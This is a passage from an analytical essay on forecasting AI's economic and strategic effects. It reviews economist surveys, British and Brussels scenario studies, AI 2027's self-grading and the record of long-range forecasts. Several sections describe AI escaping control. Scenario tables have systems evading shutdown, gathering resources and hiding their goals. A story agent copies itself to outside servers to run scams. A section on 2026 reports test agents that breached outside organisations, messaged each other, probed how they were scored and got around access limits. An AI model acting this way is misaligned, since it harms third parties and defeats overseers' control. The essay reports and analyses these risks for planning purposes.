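For comparison, growth averaged 2.4% in the five years to 2025, participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the richest tenth owned 71.2% of wealth in 2023. The economists' growth forecast of 2.5% is close to the recent average but well above the two official projections for the late 2040s that the study cites, 1.3% and 1.6%.

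Even the rapid scenario has precedents. The American economy grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last owned 80% of wealth in 1939.

The main reason economists gave for expecting so little extra growth from such capable AI was slow adoption, since electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. For 2030, their median growth forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities they gave the scenarios produces about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast.

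Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. The economists' forecasts put the participation rate at 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Applied to about 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference is 11 million people, which the team rounds down. This calculation assumes that AI displaces nobody in the slow scenario, and the team acknowledges that the two scenarios may differ in other ways too.

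Most of this loss would not appear as unemployment, because people who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed. Under rapid progress, economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6% in 2050, and AI experts expected 8%.

AI experts also expected faster growth to do less for ordinary households. Under rapid progress, they forecast an inflation-adjusted median household income of $95,000 in 2050, while the economists forecast $100,000. They expected workers to receive 40% of national income, compared with the economists' forecast of 45%.

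The ranges around all these medians are wide. Under rapid progress, the typical economist's 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2050 were 1.0% and 7.0%. When the team pooled the economists' probabilities, participation had about a one-in-seven chance of being below 45%, a level with no precedent in the modern American economy.

### What one percentage point does over 25 years

The difference between growth of 2.5% and 3.5% sounds small, but it compounds. Over 25 years,

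$$1.025^{25} \approx 1.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.035^{25} \approx 2.36$$

so the faster economy ends up about 27% larger. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates $54.7 trillion against $43.7 trillion in 2050, a gap of 25%, because in its version growth in the rapid scenario starts at 3.3% and reaches 3.5% only in the late 2040s.

Output would multiply by 3.6 over 25 years at the AI experts' figure of 5.3% a year. Some researchers have discussed growth of around 30% a year once AI can replace most human labour, which would multiply output by about 700 over the same period. No group's median was close to 30%. The AI experts and the economists are much closer to each other on growth than either group is to people who expect explosive growth.

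The experts may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility about their own survey, which displayed historical data prominently. The 2018 survey also supplied a century of growth rates, and Resources for the Future gave its experts a spreadsheet with OECD figures from 1915 to 2014. Such data help prevent wild answers, but they may also discourage experts from forecasting a break from past trends. A future survey could test this by showing the historical data to only half of its respondents.

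### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at OpenAI, reviewed forecasts of AI's economic effects in October 2025. He concluded that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human services. Acemoglu, for example, has estimated that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while other economists have built models in which growth explodes. They may share much of the same economics but assume different AI capabilities.

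Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how much the economists' forecasts vary in total and split the variance of growth, $G$, by AI scenario, $S$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = E[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid S)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[G \mid S])$$

The first term is the variation that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is the variation in expected growth across scenarios. The team then divided each term into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement among economists.

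| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

About 5% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts lies between AI scenarios, and nearly all of that 5% comes from individual economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3% of the variance, compared with 16.1% for disagreement about growth within a given scenario. In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen highlighted a statement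 that wrongly attributes the 5% to disagreement about AI's capabilities.

This result depends heavily on the choice of respondents. Disagreement about AI looks unimportant partly because most of these economists think AI would affect growth only modestly. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If everyone believed that rapid progress added ten points, the same gap would change the forecast by 1.3 points, which is more than the distance between the upper and lower quartiles of the economists' growth forecasts.

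Cunningham was comparing a wider range of opinion, and the survey may have missed people at the far end of that range. Some AI experts did forecast growth well above 10%, but the team capped those forecasts at 10% when it pooled them. Still, the difference between the economists' and the AI experts' growth forecasts is hard to attribute to different expectations about AI in 2030. The two groups gave moderate or rapid progress almost the same combined probability, but under rapid progress the economists forecast 3.5% growth for 2050 and the AI experts forecast 5.3%.

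The scenario wording matters more for 2050 because the three descriptions stop in 2030. Two economists who agree that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 might disagree about what it will do in 2045, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. This may be one reason why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the variation in participation in 2030 but 39.7% in 2050.

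Karger and colleagues acknowledge two other difficulties. Each scenario combines progress in thinking with progress in robotics, so respondents could picture different mixtures of the two. The "rapid" scenario also covers everything from just past the threshold to far beyond it. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

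The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because the survey collected full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. Disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as economic disagreement. The economists disagreed widely on this, with quartiles of 16.8% and 60.0% for the probability of the slow scenario. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 points, so moving from one quartile to the other changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point. Merging the scenarios inflates the economic share, but not nearly enough to reverse the result for 2030.

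A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the 2026 study's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts. This provides some further support for the study, because the economic forecasts should also have differed if expectations about AI were the main cause of disagreement.

For economists like those surveyed, the evidence for 2030 therefore favours Karger and colleagues, but it does not settle why such economists differ from people who expect explosive growth. To find out, researchers would have to recruit more people who expect explosive growth, describe AI's abilities in the 2040s as well as in 2030, and leave very high growth forecasts uncapped. If both groups forecast similar growth for the same AI abilities, Cunningham would be right about the wider debate.

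## Scenario studies that begin with advanced AI

The 2026 survey of economists and AI experts set out three rates of AI progress and asked how the economy would change under each. A few recent scenario studies extend this approach to the whole world, treating the speed of AI progress as the first uncertainty and then working out how companies, governments and armed forces would respond. The American and British security studies instead started from rivalry between states and left technology in the background.

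These studies look only about three to seven years ahead. The British government's latest AI scenarios stop at 2030, with a few notes on 2040, because outcomes become far less certain by then. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote its scenarios year by year because a single year can change the strategic situation, and warned that even a month or two can alter the outlook for AI. A short horizon lets readers check many claims soon after publication, but it leaves little room for slow changes such as population ageing or global warming.

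### The British scenarios of 2023

Officials wrote the first British set of scenarios quickly, to inform the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) first made it public. The team consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, chose five uncertainties, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Morphological analysis reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The scores below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

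| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Because the experts voted for variety, the final five are no guide to which futures they thought likely.

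The Government Office for Science deliberately left any largely favourable future out of its five scenarios and described a good outcome separately. Civil servants were going to test new policies against the scenarios, so these could not already include British policies, and most of the experts thought AI would need some British policies to go well. The omission is reasonable for a stress test, but it makes the five scenarios a poor sample of what could happen. Planners also need favourable cases, for instance to see whether a new rule would block benefits that were about to arrive.

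The omission may also have affected the Office's research on public opinion. A research company discussed the five scenarios, which the Office had written to be difficult, with members of the public. Participants ranked safety above capability and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities.

### AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science updated the set in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops. The sixteen outside experts who advised or reviewed drafts included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek. The team made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because a technology can be widely used without putting people out of work.

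The scenarios fall into three groups by rate of progress. If progress has slowed by 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it has continued, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it has taken off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
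| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores are not comparable with those of 2023, because a capability score of 1 in the new set still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The Office renamed "AI Disappoints" "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint outright. It also added "Augmented Growth", the most favourable of the five scenarios, to balance risks and opportunities.

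In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power and specialised data, and AI share prices fall. Businesses adopt AI about as slowly as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. In "Open Frontier", AI is equally capable, but conflict in East Asia makes chips scarce. Models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the leading ones, which benefits many countries as well as criminals.

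Continued progress in AI can lead to two different labour markets. In "Augmented Growth", social, legal and practical limits keep people involved in most tasks, companies mostly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff, and wages rise. In "Transformation Economy", most companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad.

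In "Take-Off", AI speeds up its own development and compresses decades of scientific progress into a few years. Again only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, yet the economy grows rapidly, whereas in "Transformation Economy" unemployment and falling wages reduce spending so much that there is almost no extra growth. The Government Office for Science attributes the difference to its assumption that luxury spending and an investment boom replace the lost demand in "Take-Off". A finance ministry would want to examine that assumption closely, because the difference in growth depends on it. The Office says that government economists are still modelling how automation affects growth.

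The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its planning. It assumed advanced AI and kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". A hospital plan could work in all three scenarios and still fail if AI progress slowed. The British defence scenarios left a similar gap.

### Control and delegated autonomy

The Government Office for Science separates the question of whether AI stays under control from the question of how much freedom people give it.

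| Scenario | What people let AI do | Does it stay under control? | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Routine digital tasks, with regular checks | Mostly, though agents sometimes delete files or fall to hijackers | Agent with delegated authority |
| Open Frontier | Much more, especially in digital industries | Usually, but some systems evade shutdown and gather resources | Agent, occasionally independent actor |
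| Augmented Growth | Long tasks, with people reviewing most results | Generally | Agent with delegated authority |
| Transformation Economy | Whole projects, with people approving strategy | Generally | Agent with delegated authority |
| Take-Off | Whole projects and critical systems | No, because the leading system hides its goals | Independent actor |

AI is equally capable in the first two scenarios, but control fails seriously in only one. The Office therefore does not assume that only very advanced AI could cause a loss of control. In "Open Frontier", people can easily strip the safeguards from open models, and failures can spread among interacting agents.

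The security score mainly reflects whether AI does what its operators intend and whether criminals can exploit it, so it can be high even while people lose influence. In "Transformation Economy", managers keep the final say on strategy but overrule AI less and less. The Office lists this gradual handover as one of three ways people could lose control completely, along with a system that pursues its own aims and a malfunction in software that runs critical infrastructure. It adds that companies may skip human approval because it slows their systems and makes the companies less competitive.

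Its best evidence on delegation comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The Institute examined over 1,000 interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. In finance, the interfaces that appeared between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let AI move assets or trade as well as read data. This shows what developers made possible, but not how often anyone let AI make such decisions.

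### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre began with 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent.

Four of the nine concern the technology: whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks, whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers can keep AI aligned with their goals once people can no longer judge its work. The other five concern competition and politics:

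- whether the United States is less than a year ahead of China
- whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others
- whether very powerful open models are available
- whether the American and Chinese governments have launched large rival projects
- whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding safety agreement

The Centre left job losses off its list of parameters because it regarded them as a consequence of what AI can do. It also left out public backlash and a global economic crisis, which it saw as causes that work through the other parameters.

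Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team examined pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It published some of its reasons, so readers can question them. For example, it ruled out scenarios in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone and America has only a narrow lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. But by the Centre's definitions, a Chinese company a year ahead would satisfy both conditions, so the exclusion makes sense only if the leading developer has to be American.

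The Centre also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, arguing that governments would not care enough. But governments can race towards something that does not yet work, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The team excluded other scenarios under its relevance test. For example, it left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, though it did not consider that scenario unlikely. The resulting set, like the British one of 2023, leans towards bad outcomes.

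Starting in September 2024, 20 experts from universities, civil society and government commented on drafts. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry. It describes the process as inspired by Delphi, but the process lacked the anonymity and statistical summary that Dalkey considered essential, because the experts debated openly and gave comments instead of numerical estimates. Their comments changed the scenarios. In the first draft, an arms race always led to acute conflict. After reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, the team added that as a second ending.

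### Five scenarios with ten endings

| Scenario | Main story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Shortages of data and investment slow progress | *A bright winter*: modest, cheap AI becomes widely useful | *Decentralised mayhem*: people strip the safeguards from an open model, and cyberattacks spread |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable agents | *The agent economy*: growth rises modestly, and a European company competes | *Silicon blackmail*: American companies suspend services in Europe in a fight over regulation |
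| Diplomacy | An AI agent escapes its developer's control, and governments start to cooperate | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty licenses a few developers, and world growth reaches 7% a year | *Unstable pause*: safety research falls behind, and rivalry weakens the limits on AI |
| Arms race | The United States and China build secret military AI projects | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan, and largely automated forces fight | *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce |
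| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | *The cognitive revolution*: abundance and government led by machines | *Loss of control*: AI only pretended to serve people |

The stories end between 2028 and 2032. AI mostly acts on delegated authority, and the clearest exceptions are "Loss of control" and an incident in "Diplomacy". In the latter, set in late 2027, a user asks a personal agent called Nova to make quick profits. Nova copies itself to outside servers, runs scams and collects about $140,000 before the authorities shut it down. The user set the goal, but nobody had authorised Nova's methods, and for a time its developer did not know that it had escaped.

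The two endings of "Diplomacy" follow from the same summit, hotline between Washington and Beijing, and ban on releasing more capable models. They differ because in one, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, while in the other, AI stops reasoning in readable text and becomes harder to inspect. International cooperation gives researchers more time in both endings, but whether that time is enough depends on their progress. The Centre for Future Generations also describes how, in the second ending, the ban prevents safety researchers outside the companies from studying the most advanced models, a side effect that policymakers could plan for.

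### Asking experts about likelihood

Neither the British government nor the Centre for Future Generations assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Centre considered doing so but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each path seriously and think about the decisions that lead to it.

In *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control*, Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey (2023) surveyed specialists in the public and private sectors about the likelihood and impact of different features of a future with advanced AI. The specialists were fairly confident that many AI systems would interact with one another, but much less certain that a single powerful agent would emerge. They were also concerned about systems that do not share people's goals and that seek influence.

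Such ratings can show which developments experts consider both likely and serious, but they do not give the probability of a whole scenario. The survey also predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so its respondents were judging systems that nobody had yet used.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single story with specific dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the story, a fictional American company automates programming early in 2027 and has an AI far beyond human ability by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI exterminates humanity and another in which the company slows down and keeps control.

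The Brussels scenarios drew on *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations included Kokotajlo and Lifland among the 20 experts it consulted, and it used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own. In both works, China steals the leading American model early in 2027, but because of these links they should not count as two independent forecasts of a theft.

The authors have since graded their story against events. They concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the story's pace, and by July 2026 they put it at "more like 75%". At a constant pace $p$, an event that comes $T$ months into the story takes $T/p$ months in reality. The story takes about 32 months to reach its most advanced AI, so

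$$\frac{32}{0.65} \approx 49 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{32}{0.75} \approx 43$$

The first pace would move that event to about May 2029 and the second to about November 2028. The pace may change, though, because AI speeds up its own development in the story, and nobody yet knows whether real AI will do so to the same degree.

The forecasters published an unflattering first grade of their own forecast, which suggests good faith. But they also decided which statements to count and how to combine measures such as test scores and investment into one percentage. Outsiders can repeat the grading because the story has dates, but they could reach a different figure from the same events. The grade also covers only the opening of the story, in which AI gets better at programming and companies spend more on it. It provides little evidence about the more contested claims that automated research will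 cause explosive progress and that AI will deceive its makers.

### Measured progress up to October 2026

METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a software task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person needs, before AI fails half the time. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for February 2026. In its "continued" trajectory, AI completes tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer by 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, which requires

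$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

doublings. The Office's own evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would put month-long tasks in spring 2028. Both the AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic estimated about four months in 2026, which would put them in spring 2027. What the Office calls a continuation is therefore slower than the trend it cites, at least in software. The Office warns that METR's measure says little about messier kinds of work, and its trajectory covers most of what remote workers do.

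"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" are harder to reconcile with the same calculation. In both, progress slows only after 2028, yet AI in 2030 handles software tasks that take a person days. Even with a seven-month doubling time, AI would be handling tasks that take a person about two months by the end of 2028. In spring 2026, METR had already measured at least 16 hours, or two working days, for one of Anthropic's models, though it considers its tests unreliable beyond that length. A slowdown remains possible, but it would have to start much earlier or be limited to work other than programming.

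The Centre for Future Generations made more specific claims about 2026.

| Scenario | What happens in 2026 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Investment dries up and progress levels off | Wrong so far: companies are spending far more, and models are still improving |
| Big AI | American companies lead, and a shortage of chips holds China back | Partly right: American models lead, but Chinese companies make the strongest open models |
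| Diplomacy | AI becomes more capable faster than it becomes safer, and agents exploit flaws in their tests | Largely right |
| Arms race | A leading model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and secret state projects begin | Right about hacking ability, while secret projects are impossible to check |
| Take-off | AI agents double the pace of work on algorithms at the leading companies | Right about the direction, but outsiders cannot verify the speed |

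The "Plateau" scenario has fared worst. In the spring, the four largest American technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. "Take-off" has gained some support from AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. But in an independent test published in July, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on research questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

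### Agents beyond their authorised scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI reported that another agent had got around limits on its internet access during training.

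These incidents fit "Diplomacy" best. "Diplomacy" expected AI to exploit the tests that developers use to train it, and placed the first serious escape in late 2027, more than a year after the real incidents. In September 2026, the United States also announced a channel to China for AI incidents, much like the hotline in the scenario. The political response has otherwise differed. The fictional president asks companies to pause, while President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

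Among the British scenarios, the incidents make "Slow Burn" even less plausible. Its agents surprise people by deleting emails or documents, but real agents did something more serious within five weeks of the scenarios' publication. "Open Frontier" includes rogue systems that coordinate large numbers of copies, but it associates weak control mainly with open models, whereas the agents of 2026 were being tested at leading companies. The incidents could also be an early stage of "Augmented Growth", in which dangerous failures lead to much better safety techniques.

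They provide much less support for "Take-Off". In that scenario, AI has a hidden, lasting goal of resisting control, whereas METR found a narrower aim connected with the test itself. The developers in "Take-Off" also dismiss safety concerns under the pressure of a race. In 2026, however, OpenAI paused some of its work with its most capable models and, according to press reports, shelved the release of one that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Companies may behave differently if a rival pulls ahead.

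The July agents had been assigned hacking tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence about how AI behaves in ordinary office work. It does show that agents can go beyond a delegated task even when no one has given them a harmful goal.

### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

More than sixty years after its first long-range forecast, RAND examined how well people can forecast AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. It found that estimates of AGI's arrival had moved earlier across several methods, but that all the methods had significant limitations.

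Sarma and colleagues' main finding on validation is that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration. The tests that forecasters use to track progress also stop being useful, because AI systems often reach the top scores within two years or have seen the questions in training. The most influential forecasting models have received almost no checking from outside the teams that build them. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent reviewers who challenge a model's assumptions and compare its predictions with events. *AI 2027*'s grades compare its predictions with events but are not independent.

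Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review's text, while RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet those three companies are among them. Human checks can catch factual errors but are less likely to reveal that a draft left out an objection or framed a question in a convenient way. RAND disclosed how the text was drafted, so readers can at least take this into account.

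Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They think governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasts that are conditional on decisions, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does not help a minister judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. The British scenarios leave out British policy, so a department has to work out the effects of its policies itself.

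The review also suggests that planners change their assumptions if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, AI could reach the first threshold in 2027. Anthropic's figure of 26% looks like rapid progress towards the second, but it covers one company, and "leading" research under human supervision may not be the same as automating it. To use this second threshold, a government would first need a measure that the companies do not produce themselves.

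## How accurate long-run expert forecasts have been

Few forecasts of AGI have come due, so evidence about long-run judgement has to come mainly from older forecasts on other subjects. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such evidence while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation whose staff have to guess what a grant will achieve many years later. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports learning little about forecasts of ten years or more, largely because of how people had written them down.

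### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge right or wrong. One from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked. It was too high, since the actual figure was just under 370.

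Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to check if nobody collected the right figures. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters also leave out how confident they are. A forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

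A good score may also mean only that the questions were easy, and few old studies allow a comparison with a simple method. For example, a 1980 forecast expected world population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was only 3% too high, which looks impressive. But population was growing by about 1.8% a year in the mid-1970s, and anyone who assumed that this would continue would have calculated

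$$4.1 \times 1.018^{25} \approx 6.4 \text{ billion}$$

which is 4% too high. The experts beat a pocket calculator by about one percentage point. Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, expect simple trend curves like this one to dominate forecasts thirty years ahead, though they add that trends will certainly break. Experts therefore have the most to contribute if they can foresee a break.

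Muehlhauser also doubts that forecasters had much reason to try hard. He found no sign that the organisers of even the best-known studies had later checked the results, and the organisers rarely had forecasters compete on the same questions. Without a contest or a randomised experiment, it is difficult to tell which methods worked. He commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier study had been unusually transparent, but the new one had many of the same problems.

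Lists of famous forecasting blunders and lists of famous successes are equally weak evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts are, because the people who compiled them already knew the outcomes. The blunders therefore don't show that long-range forecasting fails.

### The hundred forecasts in *The Year 2000*

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the forecasts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) examines this exercise in detail.

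The judges independently marked each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 simply wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average mark of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best marks went to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computing, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The worst went to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

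Albright reported in 2002 that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Chips became cheaper and faster throughout the period, so anyone who expected this to continue could foresee many of the advances. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of less likely possibilities. Their forecasts on computing succeeded because they expected machines to become cheap and common, and predicting when machines will think takes a different skill.

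The 45% depends on a peculiar scoring rule that mixes up whether something happened with how impressive it was to predict it. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the forecast would fail with an average of 2.125, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it would pass with an average of exactly 2.

Hindsight affects the second of these judgements most. Someone who has used computers at work for twenty years cannot easily judge how surprising that would have seemed in 1967. Hindsight also makes it easier to match a vague phrase to a real event, and the judges disagreed most about vague items such as new techniques for keeping fit. The score depends too on which 100 innovations Kahn and Wiener chose to list, and a different 100 could have scored much higher or lower. Some of those they chose, including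 several uses of lasers, already existed in an early form.

Their confidence is easier to criticise. They wrote that a responsible expert would call each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. For the less likely list, they suggested even bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning chances between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have put everything on the main list above 83%, which is a little too strict because the two ranges could overlap. But even if "very likely" meant only 65%, a success rate of 45% shows clear overconfidence, unless the scoring rule rejected many innovations that had arrived.

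### Karnofsky and Luu on past futurists

Two writers examined the predictions of individual futurists and reached different conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI could make the coming century the most important in history, and he wanted to know whether such claims deserve any trust. He concluded in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) that past predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The software engineer Dan Luu examined a different group of futurists and found their record poor.

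Karnofsky chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, had probably thought carefully about their predictions, and were not famous merely for having been right. Arb Research, a small consultancy, spent about eight weeks finding and scoring predictions from the three writers' nonfiction.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to keep his own opinions from influencing the choice. Most had made too few checkable predictions to score, or had worded them too vaguely. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu then added people he remembered as good predictors, which he acknowledges introduces bias. Among them, the programmer Steve Yegge got 50% right and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan's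 perfect score came mostly from betting against other people's rash claims, which is a safe way to be right but gives little idea of what new technology will bring.

The two assessments disagree partly because they cover different kinds of forecasters. A list of well-known futurists favours people who make bold claims for a living, whereas Karnofsky picked writers with a separate career. Neither sample includes an expert panel, so neither tests the methods behind most scenario studies.

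Scoring rules can produce an equally large difference. Suppose 20 of a writer's 100 predictions clearly came true, 50 clearly failed, and 30 came partly true or were ambiguous. The writer's accuracy is 20% if only clear successes count, 29% if the scorer leaves out the 30 doubtful predictions, 35% if each of those earns half a point, and 50% if they all count as successes. Kurzweil gave himself 86% for his predictions about 2009. Even allowing for different lists of predictions, much of the gap between that score and Luu's 7% must come from how strictly each man read the wording.

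Scorers also have to decide how much credit to give easy predictions. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs as well as to see each other. The part about documents was perceptive, but video calls were much easier to foresee because a telephone company was demonstrating them at the World's Fair that had prompted his article.

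Karnofsky and Luu also use the record for different purposes. Karnofsky thinks that the case for transformative AI is better supported than the three novelists' predictions were, but that even equally good odds would justify giving it far more attention. If a third of such forecasts come true, it makes sense to prepare for them but not to rely on any single one. Luu mainly wants to know whether people who plan decades ahead can trust their forecasts. He found that the poor predictors applied one big idea to everything and rarely examined their past errors, while the good ones knew their subject deeply. That finding is plausible, but the good predictors came from his biased sample, and he compared the two groups after seeing how they had done.

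### Political forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who urged the National Intelligence Council to publish probabilities, avoided many of these problems in a study of political experts that he began in the 1980s. Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two within their specialism and two outside it. The possible answers to each question covered every outcome and did not overlap. For example, Tetlock asked whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over the next ten years. He could therefore compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that gives each of the three answers a one-in-three chance.

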